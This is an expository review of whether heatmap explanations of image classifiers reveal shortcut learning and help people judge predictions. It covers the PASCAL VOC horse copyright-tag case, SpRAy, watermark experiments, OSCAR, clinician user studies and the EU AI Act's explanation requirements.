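These comparisons probably overstate how well the method would work in practice. Gjølbye and colleagues tuned the settings of every attribution method on separate images for which they knew the correct regions. That makes the comparison fair, but a hospital with an unexplained classifier couldn't tune the settings this way because it wouldn't know the correct regions. The method also needs training images in which the same position shows roughly the same thing. Standardised brain scans meet this requirement, but Gjølbye and colleagues warn that ordinary photographs may not.

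## Whether region explanations reveal shortcuts

A heatmap may mark healthy tissue that a network uses to correct for exposure, or a hospital's label in the corner of the scan. The label is a shortcut, a feature that predicts the right answer in the training data but not where people will use the classifier. Finding shortcuts is one of the main reasons people give for making heatmaps. Delzer and Bender (2026), in *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans*, cite a pneumonia-detection network that relied on markers in the X-rays, which differed between hospitals. Test scores often fail to reveal shortcuts because the test images usually come from the same source as the training images and contain the same shortcuts.

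### The horse and the source tag

In 2015, Bach and colleagues reported the best-known case of a heatmap revealing a shortcut, when they compared a Fisher vector classifier with a neural network on the PASCAL VOC 2007 benchmark. The two recognised horses about equally well, with an average precision of 80.45% for the Fisher vectors and 81.60% for the network. But in the heatmaps for one photograph of a horse and rider, the network's relevance lay on the horse and rider, while almost all of the Fisher vector classifier's relevance lay in the bottom left corner, on a small copyright tag naming the source of the picture.

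About a fifth of the horse photographs had such a tag, in both the training and the test images, because they came from the same online collection. Researchers had used the benchmark's 9,963 images for years without noticing. Lapuschkin and colleagues edited photographs to find out whether the tag really affected the prediction:

| Photograph | Does the Fisher vector classifier report a horse? |
|---|---|
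| Horse with a tag | Yes |
| The same horse, tag removed | No |
| Sports car on a meadow | No |
| The same car, tag pasted in | Yes |

Removing the tag hardly changed the neural network's prediction. Lapuschkin and colleagues called the Fisher vector classifier a "Clever Hans" predictor, after a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was watching its trainer's reactions.

The edited photographs are much stronger evidence than the heatmap. Each pair differs only in the tag, so the tag must have changed the prediction. The table covers only two scenes, but Lapuschkin and colleagues also compared the test photographs with and without a tag. The Fisher vector classifier detected considerably more of the horses in the tagged photographs, while the tag made little difference to the network.

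However, their claim that the classifier relied "mainly" on the tag is too strong. Four-fifths of the horse photographs had no tag, and the classifier still recognised many of those horses. Many of the untagged photographs came from riding competitions, and their heatmaps often marked the hurdles.

The comparison also doesn't show that neural networks are immune to such shortcuts. The network first learned from ImageNet, which contains far more varied pictures, and then from a later edition of PASCAL VOC, while the Fisher vector classifier learned only from the 2007 edition. The Fisher vector classifier also had a separate set of features for each of eight overlapping areas (the whole image, its thirds and its quarters), so training could easily give a large weight to something that always appeared in the same corner.

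It was harder to tell whether the classifiers used hurdles. Both found more horses when there was a hurdle in the picture. This could be because of the hurdle or the horse's pose, since photographers often take jumping horses from the front, which shows them upright. The heatmaps marked the hurdle for the Fisher vector classifier, and the horse and the rider's knees for the network. Lapuschkin and colleagues concluded that the network did not use the hurdle. That is plausible, but they based it on the heatmaps, so the evidence is weaker than for the tag.

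They also tested the earlier prediction that the Fisher vector classifier would fail on boats out of the water. It classified a photograph of a shipwreck on land as "aeroplane", while the network still found evidence of a boat in the wreck's outline. One picture is a weak test, but the result matches what the heatmaps had suggested.

### Relevance outside the box

Bach and colleagues measured context by dividing the average relevance per pixel outside the object's box by the average inside it. This ratio depends on which pixels the averages include. Suppose the box covers 25% of a picture and receives 40% of the relevance, spread evenly, while a tag outside the box covers 1% of the picture and receives the other 60%. If the averages include every pixel, as in the 2015 definition, the ratio is (60/75) ÷ (40/25) = 0.5. This suggests the classifier relies on the object, although most of the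 relevance is on the tag. The 2019 definition includes only pixels with positive relevance, which gives (60/1) ÷ (40/25) = 37.5.

For the Fisher vector classifier, the ratio was highest for boats and aeroplanes, because of the water and sky. It was also high for chairs, dining tables, potted plants and sofas. Even the neural network had fairly high ratios for some indoor objects. Such objects often appear together in photographs, so a network can learn to use one as evidence for another.

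A high ratio shows that the classifier uses an object's surroundings, but not whether doing so is a mistake. Rails are reasonable evidence for a train, but a copyright tag is not evidence for a horse. A low average ratio can also hide a shortcut. The neural network's ratio for aeroplanes was among its lowest, yet Lapuschkin and colleagues later found that it used a shortcut for that class.

### Sorting heatmaps into strategies

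They found it with spectral relevance analysis (SpRAy), which sorts the heatmaps for a class into groups. Each group should correspond to one way in which the classifier recognises the class, so the method uses explanations of single predictions to describe the model as a whole. It has four main steps:

1. Compute a heatmap for every image of the class.
2. Shrink all the heatmaps to the same small size, such as 20 by 20 cells.
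3. Link each heatmap to the ones most similar to it.
4. Use the network of links to estimate how many separate groups there are, then show the groups to a person.

The fourth step uses the eigenvalues of the matrix L = D − W, where W contains the similarities between heatmaps and D is the diagonal matrix of W's row sums. The number of zero eigenvalues equals the number of completely separate groups of heatmaps.

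Suppose we have four heatmaps, A, B, C and D. A and B have a similarity of 1, as do C and D, and the two pairs have nothing in common. The eigenvalues are then 0, 0, 2 and 2, so there are two groups. If A and C have a similarity of 0.1, as do B and D, the eigenvalues become 0, 0.2, 2 and 2.2. Only one is now zero, but the large jump after the second still indicates two groups. If these two weaker similarities also rise to 1, the eigenvalues are 0, 2, 2 and 4. The first jump now comes right after the first eigenvalue, so there is a single group.

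For the Fisher vector classifier's horse heatmaps, the eigenvalues jumped after the third and fourth, and Lapuschkin and colleagues identified four groups. In one group, the relevance was on the horse and rider, and in another it was on hurdles and other competition equipment. In the other two it was on the source tag, with upright pictures in one group and wide pictures in the other. The method split this one shortcut into two groups probably because it compares heatmaps cell by cell. The neural network's heatmaps formed only one group, and so did the photographs themselves, so sorting the pictures by appearance would not have revealed the tag.

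The network's aeroplane heatmaps formed several groups. In one small group, the relevance lay along the top and bottom edges of the image. The network required square pictures, so the researchers had padded each photograph to a square with strips that repeated its outermost pixels. Aeroplanes often appear against a clear sky, which made these strips plain blue. The network had learned to treat plain strips as evidence for an aeroplane. The researchers had looked through heatmaps for all 20 classes by hand without noticing this.

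They checked the finding by filling the strips in other ways. On photographs of aeroplanes, every alternative lowered the average "aeroplane" score. Random noise lowered it most, while plain sky blue lowered it less than cropping the picture or using random colours. On photographs without aeroplanes, sky-blue strips raised the score. Padding affected the roughly 3,800 wide pictures, which need strips at the top and bottom, more than the roughly 900 upright ones, which need them at the sides. These tests are better evidence than the edited horse pictures because they cover thousands of images and several kinds of change.

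Lapuschkin and colleagues warn that a camera pointed at an empty sky could cause many false alarms, although padding was not the network's main way of recognising aeroplanes. The case is also a good reason to group heatmaps, since people had missed the pattern when they looked at the maps one by one.

### Watermarks on cats and dogs

In both cases, the researchers took a marked region as a sign that the classifier had learned to use it, then confirmed this by editing images. In *Feature salience*, Clark, Oliveira and colleagues (2026) tested the first step on its own. They examined whether heatmaps mark a watermark because a network has learned that it is informative or just because it stands out.

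They took 4,800 photographs of cats and 4,800 of dogs and made three versions of the dataset. In the first, a pale, translucent watermark appeared on 80% of the dogs and 20% of the cats, so it was a useful clue. In the second, it appeared on half of each, so it was useless as a clue. The third had no watermarks. They then trained small convolutional networks on each version and tested them on all three.

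The table shows the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUROC), which is the probability that a network gives a random dog a higher "dog" score than a random cat. Guessing gives 0.5.

| Watermarks in training | Tested with an informative watermark | Tested with an uninformative watermark | Tested without watermarks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Informative | 0.92 | 0.79 | 0.86 |
| Uninformative | 0.89 | 0.89 | 0.89 |
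| None | 0.85 | 0.87 | 0.90 |

The networks in the first row used the shortcut, since their AUROC fell from 0.92 to 0.79 when the watermark stopped being informative. They had also learned a lot about the animals, because a classifier that used only the watermark would score 0.80 on the first test set and 0.50 on the second.

Clark and colleagues then used five attribution methods to make heatmaps for the same test photographs with and without a watermark. Two of the methods were forms of relevance propagation, one with the settings from the 2019 horse study. For each heatmap, they divided the average importance of the watermark's pixels by the average over the whole image. A value of 2 means that the watermark's pixels were twice as important as the average pixel. The next table gives the averages for cats with a watermark. Gradient SHAP estimates SHAP scores from gradients.

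| Method | Informative in training | Uninformative in training | No watermarks in training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deconvolution | 1.38 | 1.36 | 1.82 |
| Integrated gradients | 1.89 | 1.72 | 2.44 |
| Gradient SHAP | 1.87 | 1.70 | 2.38 |
| Relevance propagation, ε-rule | 1.97 | 1.76 | 2.32 |
| Relevance propagation, αβ-rule | 2.11 | 1.77 | 3.18 |

Without a watermark on the picture, the same pixels scored between 0.99 and 1.24. Every method gave the watermark the most importance for networks trained only on images without watermarks. A simple edge filter, which does not use a network, gave the watermark a score of 1.79.

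Across all three kinds of network, whether the test picture had a watermark explained between 45% and 67% of the variation in these values, depending on the method. In a comparison of the first two kinds, whether the watermark had been informative explained only 2% to 3%. Clark and colleagues conclude that the methods can barely distinguish an informative watermark from an uninformative one, and that heatmaps mostly reflect how much something stands out.

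The 2% to 3% figure understates the effect of training because it is a share of all the variation, including the large difference between pictures with and without a watermark. The published averages and standard errors imply that, among the watermarked cats alone, informativeness explains about 19% of the variation for the αβ-rule and 11% for integrated gradients. So the heatmaps did depend on what the networks had learned. But an auditor who has only one network and one heatmap could not interpret a value of 2.11 without the 1.77 from a comparable network that did not learn the shortcut.

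Clark and colleagues also ignored the signs of the scores, which may have hidden a useful difference. Suppose a watermark has two pixels. In one network, both have a relevance of 2 for "dog", so they add 4 to the score. In the other network, one has 2 and the other −2, so they cancel out. The average size is 2 in both networks, but the watermark raises the "dog" score only in the first. In the horse study, the tag had positive relevance for "horse". Delzer and Bender show heatmaps in which a bold watermark counts in favour of "smiling" and against "not smiling", after training on data where smiling people usually had the bolder watermark.

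A heatmap that marks an uninformative watermark may still be right about the network. Networks trained without watermarks did worse when watermarks appeared, with an AUROC of 0.85 or 0.87 instead of 0.90, so the watermark probably affected their scores. Networks trained on images with uninformative watermarks may have used the watermark's pixels to subtract it from the picture, as with a suppressor variable. A faithful heatmap could mark the watermark in either case, but it would still mislead someone looking for shortcuts, because neither network had learned to associate the watermark with dogs.

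### Inverted colours and lightness

The numbers used to represent brightness also affected the heatmaps. Clark and colleagues repeated the experiment with the scale inverted, so that 0 meant lightest and 1 meant darkest. The pictures contained the same information, and the newly trained networks were about as accurate as before. Yet Gradient SHAP and the ε-rule now gave the watermarked area less importance when a watermark was present than when it was absent. Integrated gradients did the same, except with the networks trained without watermarks, where there was no visible change. Deconvolution and the αβ-rule still gave the area more importance when a watermark was present.

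Clark and colleagues take this as evidence that several of the methods respond mainly to the size of the input numbers. The baseline of zero helps to explain why. Integrated gradients multiplies each pixel's average slope by the pixel's difference from the baseline. Suppose a pale pixel has a value of 0.9 and an average slope of 0.5, so its relevance is 0.45. After inversion, its value is 0.1 and its slope is −0.5, so its relevance is −0.05. The relevance shrinks to a ninth of its size because a baseline of zero now means a white image instead of a black one, and a pale watermark hardly differs from white.

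Heatmaps that omit relevant regions are a serious problem for anyone searching for shortcuts. An auditor can test a harmless watermark that the heatmap marks and then move on, but nobody may ever think to test a harmful one that it omits. Trying both a black and a white baseline is a sensible precaution with integrated gradients.

Clark and colleagues also tested a shortcut that has no specific location in the image. They took 15,000 photographs of animals and 15,000 of vehicles, then darkened half of the animal pictures and brightened half of the vehicle pictures. Networks trained on these images had an AUROC of 0.97, which fell to 0.64 when darkening and brightening were equally common in both classes. This drop is much larger than the one in the watermark experiment.

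They measured how much of the total importance went to lightness, rather than looking at regions. If the heatmaps reflected what these networks had learned, both darkening and brightening should have increased that share, since each was a clue to the class. Four of the five methods gave lightness more importance in brighter pictures and less in darker ones, regardless of the network's training. The fifth, deconvolution, gave lightness more importance in both kinds of picture, and only in the networks for which lightness had been a clue.

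Training made some difference with the other methods too. The gap between dark and bright pictures was wider in the networks that had learned the shortcut, especially with the αβ-rule. Clark and colleagues therefore accept that informativeness may play some part. They used only small convolutional networks and mostly default settings, so it is unclear how strong these effects are in current vision transformers.

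### What the horse case still supports

Clark and colleagues argue that the horse study built a convincing story about what heatmaps can reveal from two separate facts, that a heatmap marked a watermark and that the watermark was linked to one class. They are right that the heatmap alone could not have established the shortcut. In their experiment, heatmaps marked the watermark for all three kinds of network, so treating each marked watermark as a shortcut would have been wrong for two of them.

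As well as producing a heatmap, the horse study tested how the tag affected predictions. Removing the tag changed the prediction, and adding it to a car made the classifier wrongly predict "horse". If the tag merely stood out, that would not explain why it pushed the car towards that particular class.

The neural network's heatmap is further evidence, though weaker. If heatmaps marked whatever stands out, the tag should have appeared in both classifiers' maps of the same photograph, but it appeared in only one. Part of this difference may come from the methods, because the researchers used different propagation rules for the two classifiers and the Fisher vector maps were much coarser. The experiment with cats and dogs is a better comparison in this respect because all the networks had the same design.

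Editing would probably have separated the networks in that experiment too. Adding a watermark to pictures of cats should push the scores towards "dog" in the networks that had learned the shortcut, and have no consistent effect in those for which the watermark was uninformative. The AUROC figures fit this, since only the networks that had learned the shortcut did much worse when the watermark stopped being informative. A heatmap can therefore suggest what to edit, but editing is needed to test whether the network uses it as a shortcut. This works well for a tag in a corner, but is harder for something like a patient's sex, which nobody can cut out of a scan.

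### Planted shortcuts

Heatmaps are more useful for suggesting what to test if they often lead to the real shortcut. Delzer and Bender planted or selected known shortcuts in nine small datasets and tried to find them with SpRAy. The datasets covered five tasks, four of which had two versions with differently distributed shortcuts.

The simplest task was to judge the brightness of a square, with the background's brightness as the shortcut. In the others, the shortcuts were a bolder watermark for smiling, gender for blond hair, the colouring of a hospital's slides for breast cancer, and the size of an ovarian follicle for its stage of growth. Each dataset except the follicles had 1,000 training and validation images, and in very few of them did the shortcut point to the wrong label. In the smiling dataset, for example, only 10 of the 500 people not smiling had a bold watermark.

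Ordinary validation did not reveal the problem. In the version of the smiling task where the watermark was most closely tied to the label, the network classified 94.0% of the validation images correctly. Its accuracy fell to 51.3%, about the same as guessing, on test images split equally among the four combinations of label and watermark. For the cancer slides, accuracy fell from 99.0% to 55.3%.

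SpRAy worked almost perfectly for the background brightness. For the smiling faces, it put 30 people who were not smiling into the "bold watermark" group. Only 6 of them belonged there, and it missed 4 others who did. In four of the nine datasets, including both versions of the blond hair task, Delzer and Bender could not get labels good enough to use.

These results probably still make SpRAy look more practical than it is. Automatic grouping almost never worked, so Delzer and Bender drew most of the groups by hand on a two-dimensional map of the heatmaps. They also tried many settings. They already knew which shortcut they were looking for, and they doubt that someone without this knowledge could have found the same groups. Heatmaps that looked clear did not always give good groups, and unclear ones sometimes worked very well.

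However, some of the failures may have revealed other shortcuts. Among the cancer slides, SpRAy grouped a few images that had a black bar across them and that, by chance, were all in the healthy class. Among the portraits, it grouped people by background colour. A network could have used either feature as a shortcut, but Delzer and Bender had no labels for them and did not investigate further. The tests were also unusually hard. Few images broke the pattern, and every portrait in the smiling task had a watermark that varied only in strength, whereas the source tag of 2007 was either present or absent.

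They then compared ways of repairing the networks. One of them, Right Reason ClArC (RR-ClArC), finds the direction in the network's internal activity that corresponds to the shortcut and penalises the network for responding to it. This requires knowing which images contain the shortcut. Another, counterfactual knowledge distillation (CFKD), uses an expert's feedback instead of heatmaps or shortcut labels. It realistically edits each picture to change the network's answer, for example by making the watermark bolder on a photo of a person who is not smiling. The expert then says whether the person is now smiling. If not, CFKD adds the edited picture to the training data with its original label.

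The table shows the average accuracy over the four combinations of label and shortcut, for the five datasets where SpRAy produced usable labels.

| Dataset | Before repair | RR-ClArC, true labels | RR-ClArC, SpRAy labels | CFKD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Squares, version 1 | 51.1% | 79.6% | 86.8% | 94.5% |
| Squares, version 2 | 68.1% | 92.4% | 90.4% | 91.5% |
| Smiling | 51.3% | 68.7% | 57.0% | 79.6% |
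| Cancer slides | 75.4% | 75.1% | 75.8% | 75.4% |
| Follicles | 72.5% | 79.8% | 68.8% | 83.9% |

Poor labels could undo the benefit of knowing about a shortcut. With SpRAy's labels, the repaired network for follicles was less accurate than the original. For the first set of squares, SpRAy's labels gave a better result than the true ones, probably by chance. Delzer and Bender chose each repair's settings using validation sets that, for most datasets, contained only two images from each of the rarest groups.

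CFKD gave the best results overall, but unlike the other methods, it had help from a second network trained on data without the shortcut, which Delzer and Bender used in place of a human expert. Bender also helped to develop CFKD, so an independent comparison would be valuable. Still, its good results make sense, because it changes the picture and checks how the classifier responds, as Lapuschkin and colleagues did with the tag.

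### Comparing a network with a control

Achara, Triantafillou and colleagues (2025), in *Localising Shortcut Learning in Pixel Space via Ordinal Scoring Correlations*, still use heatmaps but add the comparison that a single map lacks. Their method, OSCAR, tests whether a classifier uses a particular attribute, such as a patient's sex, as a shortcut. It requires three networks:

- the network under examination, for instance one that detects Alzheimer's disease in brain scans
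- a control trained for the same task on data in which the disease is equally common in men and women
- a network trained to predict the patient's sex from the same kind of scan

OSCAR divides every scan into the same regions and ranks the regions by their average relevance in each network's heatmap. It then takes each region's median rank over all the test scans to get one ranking per network. If the examined network uses sex as a shortcut, its ranking should be closer than the control's to the ranking of the network that predicts sex.

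One of the measures is a partial correlation, which can remove the agreement that the control already accounts for. Suppose the examined network's ranking has a correlation of 0.6 with the sex network's ranking and 0.5 with the control's, and the last two have a correlation of 0.4 with each other. The standard formula gives

(0.6 − 0.5 × 0.4) ÷ √((1 − 0.5²)(1 − 0.4²)) ≈ 0.50

Most of the resemblance therefore remains after the correction. If the three networks' heatmaps marked the same regions only because those regions stand out, the correction would remove much of the 0.6 correlation. This addresses part of the problem that Clark and colleagues found, although differences in training could still change how strongly a conspicuous region affects each network.

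Achara and colleagues tested OSCAR on portraits, chest X-rays and brain scans. They report that the correlations were stable when training was repeated and changed with how closely the attribute and the label were linked in the training data. Weakening the suspicious regions in the test images also reduced the accuracy gap between the worst-off group and the others. They describe the evidence from the correlations as correlational. Two networks can use the same region for different reasons, for example if a part of the brain differs between men and women and also shrinks in Alzheimer's disease.

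The brain scans also cast doubt on an assumption in the original case for heatmaps, that people can check the evidence once it is marked. Networks can predict a patient's sex from a brain scan, but clinicians generally cannot identify the features that make this possible, so a doctor could look at the right region on a heatmap and see nothing wrong. OSCAR avoids this difficulty by comparing rankings instead of asking a person to judge the picture. However, it requires a record of each patient's sex and a balanced set of scans, so it can only test for shortcuts that someone already suspects. SpRAy requires neither, so Lapuschkin and colleagues could find the padding without already suspecting it.

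## Whether region explanations help people judge a prediction

Heatmaps were meant to expose shortcuts and to let an expert check a single prediction by looking at the marked regions. Researchers have since tested whether people can tell right predictions from wrong ones, anticipate what a classifier will do with a new image, and make better decisions with the classifier's help. Success at one of these tasks is weak evidence of success at the others.

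### Telling right predictions from wrong ones

For *HIVE*, Kim, Meister and colleagues (2021) ran 19 studies with 50 paid online participants each. In one task, participants saw a photograph of a bird with a network's prediction and an explanation, and judged whether the prediction was right. The researchers hid the species names so that participants had to use the explanation instead of their own knowledge.

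They tested Grad-CAM, ProtoPNet and two other networks, BagNet and ProtoTree. BagNet adds up evidence from small patches, so its heatmap shows exactly the evidence it added. ProtoTree arranges prototypical parts in a decision tree. The last column of the table shows how often participants would judge correctly if half the predictions were right, in which case guessing would give 50%.

| Explanation | Right predictions believed | Wrong predictions believed | Correct judgements |
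|---|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | 72.4% | 67.2% | 52.6% |
| BagNet | 75.6% | 57.6% | 59.0% |
| ProtoPNet | 73.2% | 53.6% | 59.8% |
| ProtoTree | 66.0% | 62.8% | 51.6% |

Suppose a network classifies 900 of 1,000 birds correctly, and a user accepts its predictions at the Grad-CAM rates. The user would accept 652 correct predictions and 67 wrong ones, so 90.7% of the accepted predictions would be correct. Accepting every prediction would give 90%, so the user would gain only 0.7 percentage points while rejecting 248 correct predictions.

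In another task, participants saw heatmaps for four possible species and tried to pick the correct one. With Grad-CAM, they succeeded 71.2% of the time when the network was right, but only 26.4% of the time when it was wrong, about the same as guessing. When the network was wrong, they could still identify the species it had chosen 53.6% of the time. The heatmaps therefore gave them some information about the network's choice, but almost none about whether it was correct. The same might well be true of faithful heatmaps, because regions of the image also lead a network to its wrong answers.

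Kim and colleagues call participants' high belief in wrong predictions confirmation bias. However, the study had no group without explanations, because people who saw neither a species name nor a heatmap would have had nothing to judge. It therefore can't show that heatmaps made people more trusting, only that they didn't help people reject most of the errors. Participants still valued the explanations. On average, they would switch to a classifier without explanations only if it were 6.2 percentage points more accurate for a low-risk use, and 10.9 points for a high-risk one.

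*On the Interpretability of Part-Prototype Based Classifiers* (2023) objects that participants in HIVE couldn't see the similarity scores that prototype networks use and had to give fine-grained ratings of vague qualities. This objection is reasonable for the ProtoPNet and ProtoTree results, but it doesn't affect the Grad-CAM results.

Medical training may not stop people from trusting wrong predictions that come with explanations. Wagner and Schlippe (2026), in *A User-Centric Analysis of Explainability in AI-Based Medical Image Diagnosis*, showed chest X-rays to 33 doctors and medical students. For each of eight kinds of explanation, participants saw one correct and one incorrect AI diagnosis. Across all the methods, half of the participants trusted the false diagnoses, and heatmaps led to the most false diagnoses. With so few X-rays for each method, one difficult image could have produced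 the result for heatmaps.

The participants also rated how understandable each explanation was, from 1 to 5. Heatmaps scored 2.73, lower than no explanation (3.24). A box around the suspected disease scored 3.67, and a box with a written report scored 4.18, though neither necessarily shows what the classifier relied on.

### Foreseeing the output for a new image

*What I Cannot Predict, I Do Not Understand* (Colin, Fel and colleagues, 2021) tested people's understanding of a network by having them predict its answers, rather than asking whether an explanation convinced them. In each of three rounds, participants studied five images with the network's answers and heatmaps, then predicted its answers for seven new images without heatmaps. One comparison group saw no heatmaps, and another saw maps, made without the network, of whatever stood out in the picture.

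The researchers recruited 1,150 people online and used three tasks. In the first, a network told huskies from wolves by the background, such as snow or grass. In the second, a network separated two plant families by their leaves. The third used a network trained on ImageNet that often confused kit foxes with red foxes. In the two animal tasks, half of the network's answers were wrong, so knowing the correct animal did not help participants predict the network's answer. The table gives participants' average accuracy over the three rounds.

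| What participants saw | Huskies and wolves | Leaves | Foxes |
|---|---|---|---|
| No heatmap | 61.6% | 75.2% | 59.9% |
| Map made without the network | 58.6% | 76.7% | 56.1% |
| Gradient | 65.6% | 84.8% | 60.0% |
| SmoothGrad | 74.0% | 85.0% | 55.6% |
| Grad-CAM | 82.5% | 82.6% | 53.7% |

Grad-CAM helped a great deal with the huskies and wolves. This is the best evidence from user studies that heatmaps can reveal a shortcut to people who do not already know about it. Gradients and SmoothGrad clearly helped with the leaves, but no method helped with the foxes.

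Colin and colleagues suggest that heatmaps show people where to look but not what to look for. Someone who sees the snow marked behind several animals classified as wolves can work out the rule, because snow is easy to name and looks nothing like grass. A marked ear is much less helpful if the network distinguishes two foxes by the ear's exact shape. Consistent with this, they found that heatmaps were less useful when the marked regions of the two classes looked more alike. This pattern is only suggestive because it comes from three tasks, but it fits the earlier example of the three portraits with highlighted eyes.

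Faithfulness did not explain the difference. Some of the least useful heatmaps for the wolves and leaves had among the best deletion scores, so a good deletion score does not mean people will learn anything from the heatmap.

Participants succeeded with wolves after learning a general rule from up to 15 explained predictions and applying it to new images. This suggests heatmaps can help people study a model, but it doesn't show that they help someone judge a single prediction, as a doctor with one scan has to.

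### Making better diagnoses

The US Food and Drug Administration has called for medical AI whose reasoning clinicians can review. Sarah Jabbour and colleagues tested whether such reviews catch errors in a randomised study published in *JAMA* in 2023. The study had 457 doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants diagnose patients with acute respiratory failure from case descriptions that included chest X-rays, according to the University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations*. Of these, 226 saw AI predictions with heatmaps and 231 saw the predictions alone, according to The Hospitalist, a medical magazine.

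Without AI, the clinicians' accuracy was 73.0%. A reasonably accurate model raised it by 2.9 percentage points without heatmaps and by 4.4 points with them. The researchers also used deliberately biased models, including one that predicted pneumonia for patients aged 80 or older. McKnight's Senior Living, a trade news outlet, reported that these models lowered accuracy by 11.3 points without heatmaps and by 9.1 points with them. The difference between these two drops was not statistically significant.

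Some of these heatmaps revealed the shortcut by clearly highlighting features unrelated to the diagnosis, such as low bone density in older patients. The clinicians still failed to compensate for the biased predictions. They saw only nine cases, some of them without AI, so they had much less chance to notice a pattern than participants in the wolf study. The study is good evidence that marking a shortcut on an X-ray does not by itself protect clinicians from it.

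Other experiments with clinicians have had similar results. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* (Ud Din, Kemna and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 51 studies in which clinicians evaluated explanations. Of the 34 that explicitly measured decisions, 23 reported a benefit. But one of those 23 was a study of 35 neurosurgeons in which nearly all the improvement came before they saw a heatmap. Their accuracy on 25 brain scans was 82.5% when they read them alone, then 87.7% with an AI prediction, and finally 88.5% with a SmoothGrad heatmap as well. The last increase was not statistically significant. Of the decisions they changed because of the heatmaps, 31% changed for the worse.

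The review also covers a trial during normal hospital work in which 45 emergency doctors received AI predictions with Grad-CAM heatmaps for COVID-19 chest X-rays. The doctors did not change their diagnoses. In another clinical deployment across three centres, diagnosis improved significantly. Neither result shows the effect of the heatmap alone, because the doctors received it together with the prediction.

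A study of 92 radiologists making 2,760 decisions is more informative about over-reliance, the tendency to accept an AI's answer when it is wrong. Heatmaps did not reduce over-reliance, even with numerical descriptions of the findings added. The researchers designed these explanations by hand, so a faulty attribution method cannot be the reason they failed to reduce it. Ud Din and colleagues left the study out of their main count because the explanations did not come from an AI.

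Some recent results look much better. In *Explainable active reinforcement deep learning improves lung cancer detection from CT images* (2026), three radiologists read 912 CT images, and their accuracy rose from 96.7% to 99.9% with Grad-CAM. However, they always read the images without heatmaps first, so seeing each image a second time may explain some of the gain. *Automated detection of hyperdense artery sign on non-contrast CT* (2026) tested ten readers looking for blood clots in the brain. AI help raised their average AUROC from 0.72 to 0.81, but the comparison was with no AI, so we can't tell how much the highlighting contributed.

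Most of these studies are small. The median study in the review had ten clinicians, and the reviewers rated only eight studies as having a low risk of bias. Larger and better-controlled studies were more likely to find no benefit from adding a heatmap.

### How heatmaps mislead, and when they help

A highlighted area can lead people to supply the reason for a prediction themselves. Suppose a network reports pneumonia and its heatmap marks the lower left lung. A doctor looks there, finds a faint shadow and concludes that the network detected it too. The network may instead have responded to the edge of the heart or a wire on the patient's chest. In that case, the doctor believes the diagnosis because of a shadow that didn't affect the prediction, and that the doctor might have dismissed without the heatmap.

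This would help explain why heatmaps improve people's opinions of AI more reliably than their decisions. Across all types of explanation in the review, 24 of the 33 studies that explicitly measured trust found an increase. Only six studies explicitly tested whether explanations stopped clinicians from accepting wrong answers, and two found that they did. In an eye-tracking study, doctors paid no more attention to heatmaps when the AI's advice was unsafe. Clinicians may not notice the problem, since a study of 27 ophthalmologists found that they often overestimated how well they understood AI outputs.

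In a breast cancer study with 28 clinicians, researchers started with the AI's answer and added confidence scores, then maps of the tumour's location. The extra detail made the system harder to understand and lowered diagnostic accuracy, while trust stayed about the same.

Heatmaps can also reduce users' trust in a system. In *Multimodal Attention-Aware Fusion for Diagnosing Distal Myopathy* (2025), seven radiologists reviewed heatmaps for a muscle disease and complained that the highlights were "very broad and generic" or in the wrong place. Five distrusted the model completely and the other two leaned towards distrust. They may have been right, but a poor heatmap can also accompany a correct diagnosis. Among the lay participants in HIVE, by contrast, confidence had almost no correlation with how well a heatmap covered the object. Experts may at least notice when a heatmap marks the wrong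 part of the body, which gives some support to the original argument.

Showing the evidence for more than one answer seems to help. *A Survey on Human-Centered Evaluation of Explainable AI Methods* (2025) describes a system by Cabitza and others that gives doctors separate heatmaps for competing diagnoses of spinal fractures. In a test with 16 medical professionals and 18 difficult X-rays, it improved accuracy and confidence, particularly among experienced users, but less experienced users found it more demanding. The design partly addresses Rudin's complaint about papers that show a heatmap only for the correct label, because doctors can see whether the maps for two diagnoses differ.

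Explanations that name the evidence are also promising. For prostate MRI, ten radiologists rated attribution heatmaps as hard to understand and of no clinical use, and a companion study found no improvement in detecting lesions. Seven radiologists who used an interactive explanation based on medical concepts did better at scoring the scans. These groups are too small to be conclusive, but the results fit the idea that doctors need to know what the network found as well as where it found it.

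### What European law requires

The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, requires explanation in two separate ways. Article 13 requires the makers of high-risk systems to make them transparent enough for deployers, the organisations that use them, to interpret the output and use it appropriately. Article 86 gives people a right to an explanation from the deployer when a decision based on a high-risk system's output has legal or similarly significant effects on them and they believe it has harmed their health, safety or fundamental rights. The deployer must explain the system's role in the decision and the decision's main elements.

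In July 2026, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed Article 13 and most other rules for high-risk systems, but it did not amend Article 86.

| Requirement | Systems covered | Applies from |
|---|---|---|
| Article 13, interpretable output | Uses listed in Annex III, such as biometrics, recruitment and credit | 2 December 2027 |
| Article 13, interpretable output | Products covered by Annex I, such as medical devices | 2 August 2028 |
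| Article 86, individual explanation | Uses listed in Annex III, except critical infrastructure | 2 August 2026 |

Agent Liability EU's *EU AI Act Article 86*, a guide for deployers written before the postponement, also gives 2 August 2026 as the date for the individual right. It is unclear whether anyone can use that right yet, because Article 86 covers only high-risk systems and the rules that classify systems as high-risk do not apply to Annex III until December 2027.

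Even then, patients may gain little from Article 86. As The Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026) explains, medical devices come under Annex I, so Article 86 probably doesn't cover most classifiers that diagnose disease from scans. Diagnostic classifiers put on the market before August 2028 are also exempt from the high-risk rules unless their design later changes significantly, although systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030 in any case.

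Neither article requires heatmaps or any other way of identifying the input regions behind a prediction. A heatmap could help a deployer interpret an output under Article 13, but so could clear instructions, error rates or a description of the cases in which the system fails. Under Article 86, a heatmap alone would probably be insufficient, because it does not show how the deployer used the prediction to reach a decision. Article 14, which Regulation 2026/1744 postponed on the same timetable, is more relevant to the problem in the clinical trials. It requires that the people overseeing a high-risk system be able to interpret its output correctly, taking into account the available interpretation tools, and stay aware of the tendency to rely on it too much.
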